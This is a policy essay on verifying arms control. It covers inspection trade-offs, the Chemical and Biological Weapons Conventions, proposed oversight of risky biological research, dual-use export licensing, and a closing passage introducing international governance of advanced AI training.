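### An addition to inspection

None of these arrangements replaced inspection. Euratom checks the material it owns. IAEA inspectors can enter Urenco's centrifuge halls at short notice to confirm that the machines are enriching only to the declared level. Eurodif's plant had no IAEA safeguards in 2005 because France was a recognised nuclear-weapon state, not because its ownership was shared. The IAEA group treated safeguards and export controls as the main technical barriers to proliferation and called multilateral arrangements "complementary mechanisms".

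Shared ownership can put foreign colleagues inside a plant between inspectors' visits, and it may give several countries a reason to be content with one plant. It does little about undeclared plants. The group observed that the centrifuges needed to make one bomb's worth of uranium would fit in a large office conference room, and a consortium's managers would have no right to search for such a room.

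The record also provides little evidence about breakout. Britain already had the bomb when it joined Urenco, and West Germany and the Netherlands relied on American protection. None of the three has tried to take over a shared plant, so nobody knows how much foreign partners would have delayed a government that tried.

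## When inspection can tell peaceful from military use

The 2015 agreement let inspectors into Iran's enrichment plants every day, but gave them no routine access to the military bases where engineers might have tested explosives for a bomb. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, thought a stricter agreement might not have been possible, because Iran knew that visits to the bases could have shown the United States what to bomb.

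Coe and Vaynman asked more broadly why states so seldom agree to limit their weapons, when a limit would save both sides money. The usual answer is that each side expects the other to cheat. Coe and Vaynman found this incomplete because a state can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like, and the usual answer does not explain why states refuse to do so.

### Two conditions for an agreement

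In their model, state B could arm and state A wants to prevent it. A offers B better terms in some dispute if B does not arm, and B may admit inspectors. The agreement lasts only if it meets two conditions:

- **Transparency:** inspectors must be likely enough to catch secret arming that B does better by complying.
- **Security:** the inspections must not reveal so much about B that A does better by attacking, or by building up its own forces, than by keeping the agreement.

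The first condition sets a minimum level of openness, and the second sets a maximum. The minimum is higher when B could arm quickly or would gain a lot from arming. A ban on all nuclear weapons, for example, needs closer inspection than a limit of a hundred, because a few hidden bombs matter more when nobody else has any. The maximum is lower when the places inspectors visit contain other secrets. If the minimum is above the maximum, no agreement is possible.

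An example with invented numbers, simplified to a single round of bargaining, shows how this can happen. A and B are dividing something worth 100 points. B would get 80 if it armed secretly and succeeded, and 10 if inspectors caught it. If it instead expelled the inspectors and armed openly, it would get 45, because A would respond at once. Without any help from inspections, A could get 35 by attacking B. For each percentage point that inspectors add to their chance of catching B, they also learn enough about B's defences to make an attack worth half a point more to A.

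A will keep an agreement only if it gives A at least as much as an attack would, so B can get at most the remainder. The remainder must be at least what B expects from arming secretly (the transparency condition) and at least 45 (the security condition).

| Chance of catching B | A's minimum | Left for B | B's expected result from secret arming | Transparency met? | Security met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
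| 20% | 45 | 55 | 66 | No | Yes |
| 40% | 55 | 45 | 52 | No | Just |
| 60% | 65 | 35 | 38 | No | No |
| 80% | 75 | 25 | 24 | Yes | No |
| 100% | 85 | 15 | 10 | Yes | No |

For transparency, inspectors need at least a 75 per cent chance of catching B arming secretly, but for security that chance can be at most 40 per cent. At 80 per cent, B no longer gains from arming secretly, but A would want 75 points to refrain from attacking, and B would rather expel the inspectors.

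If the same inspections revealed half as much about B's defences, any chance of detection between a third and 80 per cent would work. If they revealed nothing, any chance of about 21 per cent or more would work. Coe and Vaynman proved more generally that an agreement is always possible where inspection carries no military risk, however strongly B is tempted to cheat.

Coe and Vaynman's model leaves out false alarms, which would make agreements harder, and treats the cost of inspectors as negligible compared with the cost of weapons. It also assumes that each side knows how dangerous inspection would be for the other, which was not true in their most detailed case. In an appendix, they showed that the main results still hold when both states can arm.

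### Iraq, battleships and missiles

Between the Gulf War and the 2003 invasion, Iraq's Special Security Office had the job of both hiding the country's weapons programmes and guarding Saddam Hussein. To find out whether the programmes had ended, inspectors needed to question its staff and search the presidential palaces. At the same time, the United States was trying to organise Saddam's overthrow. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with coup plotters. On captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to him. Iraq obstructed inspectors mostly at the palaces and at sites connected with the security office, and senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

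Coe and Vaynman concluded that without the trade-off the war would not have happened. That is too confident, because the United States invaded even after inspectors reported in early 2003 that they had no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. The case better supports the narrower claim that a government with no banned weapons can still have good reason to turn inspectors away.

Between the world wars, the naval powers limited their battleships by treaty without inspection, since a battleship took years to build in an open yard and spies could count the hulls. Limits on armies or air forces would have needed inspectors, and the powers never agreed on any. Britain objected to inspectors because they would have seen how small its stocks were. A British minister spoke of the "bareness of the cupboard", and his colleagues feared that France would stop believing Britain could help it against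 Germany.

In the 1980s, American and Soviet negotiators found a way round the problem for intermediate-range missiles on mobile launchers, which satellites could not follow reliably. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it did not want Soviet inspectors in its own most secret factories. The 1987 treaty instead gave inspectors continuous access to one production site, with a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type but not how the permitted ones were built. In terms of the invented example, the sensor kept the chance of detection fairly high while reducing what each inspection revealed.

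Better instruments do not always help. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) points out that a satellite or program that makes a treaty easier to check can also make espionage more effective, so a state may have more reason to fear it.

The arms races in Coe and Vaynman's three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over two centuries. That figure shows how large their chosen cases were, but not how often the trade-off prevented an agreement.

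### Distinguishability and integration

The trade-off is worse for some technologies than for others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) tries to explain the difference by two properties of the technology.

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses of a technology. It can be judged by whether the two versions look different, are developed differently and are deployed differently, and by how long it takes to convert one into the other. A warship is easy to tell from a cargo ship because it has armour and large guns, and a cargo ship can't quickly be converted into one. Sarin, a nerve agent, and ethylene glycol, an industrial chemical, are hard to tell apart by sight or smell because both are clear, odourless liquids. When distinguishability is low, an agreement needs more inspection.

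Integration is how widely the armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. An inspector in a nuclear power station learns little about the country's tanks, but one in a drone factory may learn about commercial products and many other weapons that use the same parts. Each inspection can therefore do more damage when integration is high. Harvey described part of this problem in a 1992 briefing, published as *Application of Verification to Dual-Use Technology Export Controls and Related Issues* (Harvey, 1994). He expected American military and commercial industry to grow closer, which would make it harder to check that a buyer kept an imported item out of its weapons programmes.

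The two properties give four predictions.

| | Low integration | High integration |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to distinguish** | Best prospects, with few limits on how to verify. Example: long-range missiles after 1970 | Agreements that rely on spying or restricted inspections. Example: warships |
| **Hard to distinguish** | Intrusive inspection of a narrow range of activities. Example: nuclear material | A "dead zone" with almost no agreements. Example: cyber weapons |

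Peaceful and military uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union failed to agree on a missile freeze, partly because the Soviet space programme used the same boosters and launch sites as the missile force. By the early 1970s the military rockets were in hardened silos, while the space rockets had grown larger and flew from a few well-known centres. The United States stopped asking for inspections, and the two countries agreed on limits.

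Satellites, by contrast, became harder to distinguish from weapons. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a scientific satellite from a weapon fairly well, and the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 banned nuclear weapons in orbit but did not provide for satellite inspections. Later spacecraft could dock with a satellite to repair it, and so could presumably wreck one. When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a ban on anti-satellite weapons in 1978 and 1979, Soviet negotiators wanted it to cover the American space shuttle. The Americans insisted that the shuttle was not a weapon but could not devise a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that inspections of spacecraft might reveal too much.

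### What the comparison can support

To avoid picking convenient examples, Vaynman and Volpe listed every technology that states have used as a weapon or weapon platform since the industrial revolution, and checked the list against the texts of arms control agreements from 1816 to 2010. This gave 24 technologies, some of which changed over time, so they studied 29 episodes. They graded each episode for distinguishability and integration using a published code book, and searched the negotiating records for signs that these properties had mattered. By their own count, 23 episodes strongly supported the theory, one supported it moderately, five were neutral and none contradicted it.

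That score is less impressive than it looks, because the same researchers graded both the technologies and the outcomes, and some of the predictions are loose. They expected "modest" prospects for technologies that are not widely used but whose military and peaceful uses are hard to tell apart. They counted both the successful nuclear agreements and the failed missile freeze of 1964 as strong support for this prediction.

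Chemical and modern biological technology are harder for the theory to explain because they have identical grades. In both, military use is hard to distinguish from civilian use, and the technology is rare in military use and common in civilian use. Yet Vaynman and Volpe group chemicals with nuclear material and place biology in the dead zone. They explain in their appendix that commercial secrets mattered more in biology, where companies opposed inspection more strongly. This is plausible, but it comes from the history of the two negotiations, and the grades alone would not have predicted the difference.

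The study also leaves out components and means of production, such as semiconductors, because states had less to gain from limiting them, so it offers no direct evidence about agreements that control parts instead of finished weapons. It does not claim that technology decides the outcome, and it sets aside the balance of power, domestic politics and other factors to isolate technology's effect. It predicts that military uses of artificial intelligence will fall in the dead zone, and suggests that states might do better to restrict their observable actions than what they possess.

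Their strongest evidence is the missile and satellite histories, where the countries stayed the same while the technology changed, although other things changed too. Coe and Vaynman had credited the missile agreement of the 1970s to better spy satellites. Vaynman and Volpe replied that American analysts in 1971 described physical differences between the rockets, not sharper pictures. The better satellites and the physical differences probably both helped.

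### Inspecting an industry without owning it

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans all chemical weapons and sends inspectors into private factories, even though the chemical industry seems hard to inspect. The industry makes more than 70,000 substances worth three to four trillion dollars a year, and many of its plants could switch to making poison gas fairly quickly. The Convention took effect in 1997 and, according to SIPRI's *Chemical weapons and security threats*, had 193 member states in December 2025. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, checks that they comply.

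Under the Convention, any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon is a chemical weapon, whether or not it is on a list, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains. Inspectors cannot measure intent, so for routine work they use three lists, called schedules, and a fourth category for everything else.

| Category | Example | Peaceful use | Main rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin | Almost none outside research | No more than one tonne per country, in declared and inspected facilities |
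| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol, one step from mustard gas | Inks and dyes | Declaration and inspection above set amounts |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War | Plastics | Declaration above 30 tonnes a year, inspection above 200 |
| Other organic chemicals | Thousands of products | Nearly every industry | Declaration above 200 tonnes a year, inspection of a selection |

At a factory that makes thiodiglycol, inspectors compare the quantities in the records with what the plant has made and sold. They also look for signs of mustard gas or any other Schedule 1 chemical. The second check is more useful, because a factory without permission to make such a chemical has no good reason to have it. The schedules therefore make it a little easier to tell peaceful from military use. The company still owns the plant and decides what to produce, and the OPCW cannot license or close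 it.

Inspectors visit few plants. The OPCW planned 200 industrial inspections worldwide for 2025, down from the usual 241, and no state has to accept more than 20 a year at plants in the last two categories combined. In a country with 1,000 such plants, inspectors would visit each one about once every fifty years on average, so a government that hid weapons production in an ordinary factory would run little risk of a routine inspection exposing it. Most governments have probably had little wish to try. Specialised units used poison gas for a narrow range of tasks, and modern armies have better ways to do most of them. Coe and Vaynman's first condition requires little inspection when governments have little temptation to cheat.

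### Managed access

Western governments had insisted on inspection since talks began in 1980, and the Soviet Union accepted it in 1987. The negotiators then had to protect company secrets and those of military sites that had nothing to do with chemical weapons.

Under managed access, the inspected state cannot simply refuse entry, but it can lock papers in a safe, log off computers and cover sensitive equipment. It can ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. It can also require them to set their instruments to report only whether a sample contains a listed chemical, so that the analysis does not reveal a commercial recipe. A state that limits access must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question by other means.

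If inspectors suspect that a missile factory is hiding nerve agent, its managers could cover the missiles and let the inspectors take wipe samples from the ventilation ducts. The inspectors would learn whether nerve agent had been there and very little about the missiles. This works because they can get a clear answer from the samples without seeing the whole factory. If they needed to find out what the factory was designed to do, covering the equipment to protect secrets might also hide the evidence they needed.

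The chemical companies helped write the procedures. They were used to government inspectors, since safety and environmental rules already required detailed reports. By the 1990s, most of their processes were also old and involved few valuable trade secrets. An industry with newer methods and less regulation would have had more reason to resist.

### Declared stocks and hidden ones

Member states declared 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Inspectors watched their destruction, and the United States destroyed the last of them in July 2023, sixteen years after the original deadline. Inspection was fairly easy because the owners had declared the weapons, so inspectors only had to count them and see them destroyed. The effort still eliminated most of the world's chemical weapons, including the two largest national arsenals.

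Inspection could not show that the declarations were complete. Russia finished destroying its declared stock of chemical weapons in September 2017. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in the English city of Salisbury with a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. A few grams are enough for an assassination, and no system of industrial inspection could reliably find so little.

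Syria hid far more. It joined the Convention in 2013 under threat of American attack, after sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed over the following year. In 2020 the OPCW blamed the Syrian air force for two sarin attacks on Ltamenah in 2017. *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) observes that the government must have either kept some sarin back or started making it again.

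The inspectors had suspected for years that the declaration was incomplete, but they could not settle the matter while Bashar al-Assad's government controlled the sites and the files. That control ended when he fell in December 2024. OPCW (2026) reported that since March 2025 its staff had visited 20 locations, taken 19 samples and interviewed people who had worked on the programme. The new authorities had handed over more than 50,000 pages of documents. At least two of the locations may be places that Syria should have declared. A speaker quoted in Rev's transcript *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026) said that further visits were on hold because of the conflict in the region.

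The visits later resumed. In August 2026 inspectors verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs from Assad's undeclared weapons, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026). Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) called this the first such destruction since 2014. In November Syria destroyed a first chemical missile, Shatta (2026) reported for the state news agency in *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*.

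As in Iraq, outsiders learned the most after the government fell. Assad was fighting a civil war in which several foreign powers supported his enemies, so he had military reasons to keep inspectors away from his bases as well as weapons to hide. Outsiders could not tell the two motives apart. The destruction of 2014 was still worthwhile because it removed most of Syria's chemical weapons. No later chemical attack in the war killed as many people as Ghouta, although the loss of the stockpile may not be the only reason.

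### The inspection that nobody has requested

For such cases, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member state at very short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's governing council can block an inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. On paper, this procedure goes further than the IAEA's special inspections and avoids the veto that divided Baruch and Gromyko.

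OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) records no request for a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997, and none for the Convention's formal investigation of an alleged attack. Members have instead asked for improvised missions in Syria, Iraq, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. By May 2025, 51 members had not named the airport or border crossing where a challenge inspection team should arrive, and 107 had given no information about the radio frequencies the team could use.

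*Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argued that the United States and its allies should have requested a challenge inspection in April 2018, after an attack on the town of Douma, instead of bombing Syrian sites. An inspection would have been lawful and might have produced evidence that other governments trusted. But the state requesting an inspection may have to reveal how it knows where to look. If the accused state has time to clean the site, inspectors may find nothing and appear to clear that state of wrongdoing. The accused state can also request an inspection in return. A government that already believes its own intelligence may see little to gain from making a request.

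It is therefore hard to say how well the procedure works. The threat of a challenge may have deterred some cheating, but it is probably losing its force because no one has carried it out in nearly thirty years. Nor does anyone know whether a major power would open a secret military site to inspectors on a rival's demand, the situation in which Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is most severe. Vaynman and Volpe counted chemical weapons as strong support for their theory. That is fair as an account of why states accepted the Convention, but they did not test whether it would catch a determined cheat.

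### What an international owner would change

International management would ease the trade-off at the plants it covered. If an international body ran every enrichment plant, its staff would see everything inside, and none of it would be the host's secret. A monopoly would also give the clear signal that the consultants of 1946 valued. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar idea in a footnote. Between the wars, states could have made mechanised armies easy to detect by banning all motor vehicles, but they would have had to give up civilian cars and lorries.

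A monopoly over chemicals would have a similar drawback, since an international body would have to run thousands of factories that supply nearly every other industry. The technologies that are easiest to own have few uses outside a small number of plants. In Vaynman and Volpe's theory, states also find inspection of these technologies easiest to accept.

The international owner would still have to search for hidden plants, including on military bases. In the invented example, the chance of catching B would then be the chance of finding such a plant. Any increase in that chance would still reveal half a point's worth of B's defences, however well the owner ran its own buildings.

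The other difficulty is that any of the owner's employees could be working for a foreign intelligence service. Coe and Vaynman suggested that a neutral inspectorate could reduce the trade-off by reporting only whether a state was complying and keeping everything else confidential. This works only if the inspected state trusts every member of the team, and the CIA's use of the inspectors in Iraq shows why it might not. An international operator would have many more people in the country than an inspectorate, and the state would have to trust all of them.

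Moving staff regularly would limit how much any one of them learned about a country, but it would leave the operator with less experienced staff. The OPCW normally employs its inspectors for no more than seven years, and it said in its 2025 update that this made it hard to keep the right technical skills. Since November 2024 it has been allowed to rehire former inspectors. An international operator with the same rule would lose its engineers at about the time they knew a plant well enough to notice when something was wrong.

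## Cooperative oversight of biological research and dual-use trade

An international body could in principle run the world's enrichment plants because there are few of them, but thousands of universities, hospitals, companies and government institutes use biology every day, too many for any one body to run. Some later writers therefore sought a way to govern by consent instead of ownership. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, call this approach "cooperative management". States and companies may develop and trade a dual-use technology if they follow agreed rules on its use and disclose enough for others to see that they do. Despite its name, the approach does not require an international body to manage the technology. Gallagher and colleagues contrast it with policies of denial, in which one state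 keeps a technology to itself, allies keep it from their rivals, or suppliers jointly refuse to sell to buyers they distrust.

### The same experiment for medicine and weapons

In 2001 Australian scientists published the results of an attempt to control plagues of mice by making them infertile. They had altered the mousepox virus, which unexpectedly killed mice that were normally resistant and even some they had vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, but it is related to smallpox. Harris (2019), in *Dual Use Biotechnology Research*, called the experiment perhaps the most famous example of research with potentially destructive results.

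An inspector who visited that laboratory would have found scientists doing ordinary pest control. Vaccine developers must grow dangerous microbes and study how they infect the body and resist treatment, and a weapons designer would want the same knowledge. In *Controlling Dangerous Pathogens*, a 2007 proposal from the University of Maryland, Steinbruner, Harris and colleagues saw no valid way to divide fundamental research into beneficial and destructive kinds.

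Counting biological material does not help much. Nuclear inspectors can look for missing plutonium, but microbes multiply. Someone could take a trace from a laboratory's stock and grow more elsewhere, and the records would still match what was in the freezer.

### A treaty without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans developing, producing or possessing biological agents except for protective and other peaceful purposes. It does not limit research and has no inspectorate. The Soviet Union would not accept inspectors on its territory. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because its leaders saw little military use for them, so Western governments were willing to sign a ban they could not check. A member that suspects another of a violation can complain to the Security Council, where the accused may have a veto.

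The Soviet Union was one of the Biological Weapons Convention's three depositaries. After signing, it secretly expanded its weapons programme until tens of thousands of people worked in it, many at institutes that claimed to make medicines. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992.

In 1995 the members of the Biological Weapons Convention began to negotiate a protocol with compulsory declarations and inspections. The talks collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. According to Steinbruner and colleagues, American officials feared that it would expose commercial and military secrets, although the European Union and many non-aligned countries thought it protected them well enough. Some non-aligned governments also wanted to use the protocol to end controls on biological exports. The Americans also objected that the inspections would not detect cheating.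 If both objections were right, the draft was both too intrusive and too weak, which is the problem Coe and Vaynman described. But the United States had accepted inspectors in its chemical factories in 1997, so its tolerance for inspection was partly a political choice.

A review conference in 2022 created a working group to strengthen the Convention and put verification back on the agenda. By August 2026 its delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 per cent of a draft text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The draft would create one mechanism to review developments in science and another for cooperation and assistance. Delegates were still deciding what future discussions of verification should cover, so even full agreement would not create an inspectorate. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided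 over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The United Nations has scheduled the group's last session for 7–11 December 2026.

### The Maryland proposal

Steinbruner and colleagues wanted independent experts to review risky research before it began. Under a new treaty, every university, company and government laboratory in the world would have to submit certain projects to a local, national or international body, depending on how much harm the results could do to society.

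They judged that harm mainly by how easily a disease spreads and how severe it is. Anthrax usually kills people who inhale it without knowing, but they do not normally infect anyone else. Smallpox killed about 30 per cent of its victims and passed from person to person. The 1918 influenza killed only about 4 per cent, but it was so contagious that 20 to 40 million people died. Official lists of dangerous agents treated anthrax and smallpox alike and could not include diseases that nobody had yet made. The American list also left out the 1918 influenza until October 2005.

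| Level | Research it would review | Who would decide | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | Work that could make an otherwise unthreatening microbe much more dangerous | A committee of at least five at the institution, including a member of the public | 45 days |
| National | Work with agents that governments already regard as possible weapons, such as anthrax | A government authority, with a committee of up to 20 scientists, security experts and others | 60 days |
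| International | Work with smallpox, or work that could produce something significantly worse than any known disease | An International Pathogens Research Authority, with a committee of up to 15 scientists and security experts | 45 days |

All other research would go ahead without review. The international authority would set the categories, update them as science changed, and compare the decisions of national bodies to see whether they applied similar standards.

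National governments would license people and laboratories. Scientists, students and technicians on a covered project would have to show that they were qualified, had been trained in the risks of misuse, and had nothing disqualifying in their past, such as a serious safety violation. Cleaners and secretaries would not need a licence but would undergo background checks. Personal licences would last up to five years and laboratory licences up to ten.

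Researchers would disclose their methods, the expected benefits and the risks. At the international level, this duty would override commercial and national secrecy, but only for information directly relevant to the danger. Local and national bodies would keep their own records on separate computers, and a higher body would need permission to read a lower body's files. Reviewers could restrict publication in rare cases, for example if the results would quickly give a weapons programme a significant new ability and were not available elsewhere.

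The proposal had one working precedent. Since 1999 the World Health Organization (WHO) has reviewed all research with live smallpox virus at the two laboratories authorised to hold it, one in the United States and one in Russia. The WHO owns neither laboratory and its resolutions are not legally binding, yet Steinbruner and colleagues knew of no scientist who had broken its rules. But two laboratories are much easier to oversee than several hundred. In 2014 workers clearing a storeroom at a government campus near Washington found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s that the WHO had not known about.

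### One project at three levels

Suppose a university team wants to know why a mild virus of farm animals spreads faster in some herds than in others. The answer might lead to a better vaccine, but one of the experiments could make the virus spread more easily.

The team and its laboratory first need licences. The lead scientist then fills in a questionnaire, stating among other things whether a safer method would answer the same question. The local committee has 45 days to weigh the likely benefits against the risks. It can approve the plan, ask for changes, suggest a more secure laboratory or refer the project to a higher authority. In this case, it approves the work on condition that the team uses a weakened strain.

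A year later the virus is spreading far better than anyone predicted. The scientists must now agree with the national authority on how to store it and what to do with the results. They also want to find out whether a more dangerous virus, already on the government's list, behaves the same way. For this they need a senior university official's signature and must present the plan to the national committee in person.

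The national reviewers fear that the experiment could produce something worse than any known disease, so they send the proposal to the international authority with a statement of support. Its committee could refuse permission, and in the United States the team could then appeal to the courts. If the committee approved the experiment, it could require the team to work at a designated site under video cameras and forbid anyone to handle the virus alone. The scientists would report twice a year, and monitors could read their notebooks, interview them and take samples. Other governments would learn of the decision and, usually, the results.

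The local committee approved the first experiment because nobody expected the outcome. Reviewers who did not share the team's enthusiasm might have been more cautious. Steinbruner and colleagues relied heavily on such caution, but outsiders can also be surprised. The system would work better for the second experiment, when the danger was already visible.

Governments have had to improvise in such cases. In 2011 teams in the Netherlands and the United States produced forms of bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. By the time officials stepped in, the experiments were over, and they could control only who read the results. An American advisory board first urged the scientists to withhold the details, then supported publication a few months later. The Dutch government required the Dutch team to apply for an export licence before sending its paper to a journal.

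### Selling on conditions

Governments designed export licences mainly for goods. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a committee called CoCom to agree on what to withhold from communist countries. As the Soviet threat faded, the US National Academies proposed that CoCom sharply cut its list of dual-use items and approve sales of the remaining items, provided the seller could verify how the buyer used them. Wolfgang Reinicke, a political economist writing on the subject in the 1990s, titled one chapter "From Denial to Disclosure".

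Ashton Carter, William Perry and John Steinbruner, who later led the Maryland project, set out the wider argument, known as cooperative security, in 1992. They wanted states to agree on limits to their forces and be open about what they kept, so that threats would not build up. Consent matters most where a technology is widespread, because it is the people who work in each factory or laboratory who know what is happening there. A government that wants their information has to offer something in return, such as access to trade.

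Suppose a company wants a precision machine tool to make turbine blades, and the tool could also make centrifuge parts. If the seller's government refuses the sale, the company may buy one elsewhere, and the government learns nothing more. If the government approves the sale with conditions, the company states what the tool is for, promises not to divert or resell it, and lets inspectors visit. Harvey described American officials doing this in 1992, with checks before they issued some licences and after the goods arrived. He also thought the office responsible had far too few staff. Some Japanese manufacturers now fit machine tools with a device that disables them if they are moved without permission.

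Such a sale had a Cold War precedent. In 1970 Britain wanted to sell fast computers with American parts to a Soviet physics institute at Serpukhov. The US Defense Department objected, but other officials thought Britain's proposed safeguards would sufficiently reduce the risk that Soviet engineers would use the computers to design missiles. According to Gallagher and colleagues, President Nixon let the sale go ahead.

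When Russia agreed to sell India rocket engines and the technology to make them, one of Yeltsin's advisers called for close international supervision of the sale, but the United States imposed sanctions on the Russian and Indian organisations anyway. The United States had some reason to do so, because supervisors cannot take back what engineers learn from building an engine. Harvey found that skilled people from abroad helped a missile programme more than anything else did. Withholding the technology did not work for long either, since India developed its own engine and flew it successfully in 2014.

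Some post-Cold War proposals were less cooperative than they sounded. In *Joint Concept of U.S. and Russian Provisions*, Rogozin and Spector (1994) suggested a joint American and Russian centre to verify that dangerous technologies were not spreading. They would have allowed trade in some dual-use items under agreements, but they also wanted the two powers to lead an effort to keep advanced weapons from developing countries. Buyers in Brazil or India would have seen this as the old suppliers' club with Russia as a new member.

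CoCom closed in 1994. Under its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, members exchange information about some of their sales. Each government decides for itself what to license, and no joint inspectorate checks what the buyers do.

### What remained of the 1946 plan

Like the consultants of 1946, Steinbruner and colleagues wanted an international body to draw the line between dangerous and safe work and to move it as science changed. Besides policing research, the body would fund work on diseases that mainly affect poor countries, whose governments might otherwise see little reason to join. They also kept a version of the "red light", because doing covered research without approval would break the rules whatever its purpose. However, an unapproved experiment is much easier to hide than a uranium mine.

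The proposals for biological research dropped international ownership, so laboratories would keep their buildings, microbes and patents. *Cooperative Oversight of Dangerous Technologies* (Scheinman, 2005) treats international ownership as the only acceptable substitute for nuclear safeguards. Neither is available for biology in its nuclear form, because there is too much to own and not enough that can be measured. The Maryland system relies on expert judgement instead. The proposals for dual-use trade also dropped the international authority, since a seller could attach conditions to a machine without one.

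Without international ownership, other states would lose the warning they get when a government expels foreign managers. That warning matters if the worry is a state that wants weapons, but much less for accidents, where the scientists don't want to hide anything and mainly need someone to point out a risk they have missed.

### Burden and secrecy

Rosner observed that biologists have strongly opposed limits on their research. Steinbruner and colleagues replied that very few biologists would notice the oversight system. They searched American journals from 2000 to mid-2005 and found 310 institutions and 2,574 researchers whose work would have needed review. This work made up less than 1 per cent of the publications on bacteria, viruses and prions. About 82 per cent of these researchers would have dealt only with a local committee.

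The estimate is probably too low because it counts only published work, which leaves out secret government projects and much commercial research. It also covers the start of a boom in which the bioterrorism budget of the US National Institutes of Health rose from $53 million in 2001 to a requested $1.9 billion for 2007. The top level was also less exclusive than the proposal implies, since 185 researchers would have gone only to the international authority and 133 only to the national one. Most biologists would still have no forms to fill in, even if the true figures were several times higher.

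The quality of local review is a bigger problem. American institutions already had safety committees for genetic research, but a 2004 survey by the Sunshine Project, a campaign group, found that many either never met or approved projects in bulk. About three dozen companies doing biodefence research for the government had no registered committee. Steinbruner and colleagues wanted to pay committee members, require written minutes and make review compulsory by law. These changes would help, but members would still be judging colleagues at an institution that wants the grant.

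Companies and defence ministries have more to lose from disclosure than universities do. The proposal offers them confidentiality agreements, penalties for leaks and limits on who may read the files. Steinbruner and colleagues conceded that nobody had yet defined legitimate secrecy well enough to bring these organisations under the system. They argued that secret biodefence work is itself dangerous, because other governments may assume the worst and copy it. Governments therefore have good reason to want openness from each other, but each would still prefer to hide its own weaknesses. A file on the world's most dangerous experiments would also attract spies, however well the authority guarded it.

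### Those who stay outside or cheat

Sokolski (1994), in *Proliferation*, argued for keeping export controls to prevent "future Iraqs". Before the Gulf War, Iraq had bought machine tools and other equipment for its weapons programmes, often by saying they were for civilian use. This is a strong argument against trusting buyers' statements but a weaker one against sales with inspections, although those require a buyer who will admit inspectors and a seller who will pay for them. Harvey also worried that firms in countries with strict conditions would lose business to firms elsewhere.

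One objection to licensing biological research is that terrorists would not apply for a licence. Steinbruner and colleagues answered that such groups cannot do the fundamental science in hiding and must take it, and the people trained in it, from legitimate laboratories. Overseeing those laboratories would therefore make theft and misuse harder. This argument will weaken somewhat as equipment becomes cheaper and more people acquire the skills.

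Proponents of cooperative oversight expected other countries to put pressure on any state that refused to join or exempted its own laboratories. They thought that if nearly all countries followed the rules, the Security Council could more easily demand inspections, impose sanctions or, in extreme cases, authorise force. That might work against a small, isolated country, but the largest known violator of the Biological Weapons Convention was the Soviet Union, which had a veto. Its national reviewers would have been officials of the government that ran the weapons programme, and they could have approved every project on paper.

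Steinbruner and colleagues expected routine disclosure to provide more protection than inspections after an accusation. Officials could compare a laboratory's reports with its publications, its patents and its partners' records, and an unexplained gap would stand out more if everyone else was reporting. They compared this system to financial accounting, but auditors can catch fraud because accounts have to balance, and no similar check exists for ideas or for microbes, which multiply. Cross-checking would probably expose careless universities much sooner than competent weapons programmes.

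Gallagher and colleagues found it hard to imagine the major powers returning to cooperative management in the politics of 2023, but still preferred it to denial for most new technologies. Of the five technologies they examined, export denial looked both practical and worthwhile only for hypersonic missiles, and only to keep them from spreading to more countries. They cited the Non-Proliferation Treaty, on which the Soviet Union and the United States cooperated even though they were enemies, but both governments already had nuclear weapons. Biological technology is not confined to such a small group, so an agreement would have to rest on the fear of an epidemic that could reach every country, including the one that started it.

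## Joint development or verified limits for advanced AI

Like biology, artificial intelligence (AI) has too many users for one body to run all of it, but training the most advanced models is a narrower activity. A developer runs huge amounts of data through thousands of specialised chips for months, adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can then run the model. Specialists call the chips and data centres "compute", and they measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations the chips perform.

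Because outsiders can count chips, writers on AI have returned to both approaches of the 1940s. Some want governments to build the most powerful models together, through a body that owns them. Others would leave the industry under national control, limit what it may train and send inspectors to check. One worry behind both is what a single country might do alone. Haydn Belfield, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), warned that other states may fear that a country with a national AI project will use the results against them.

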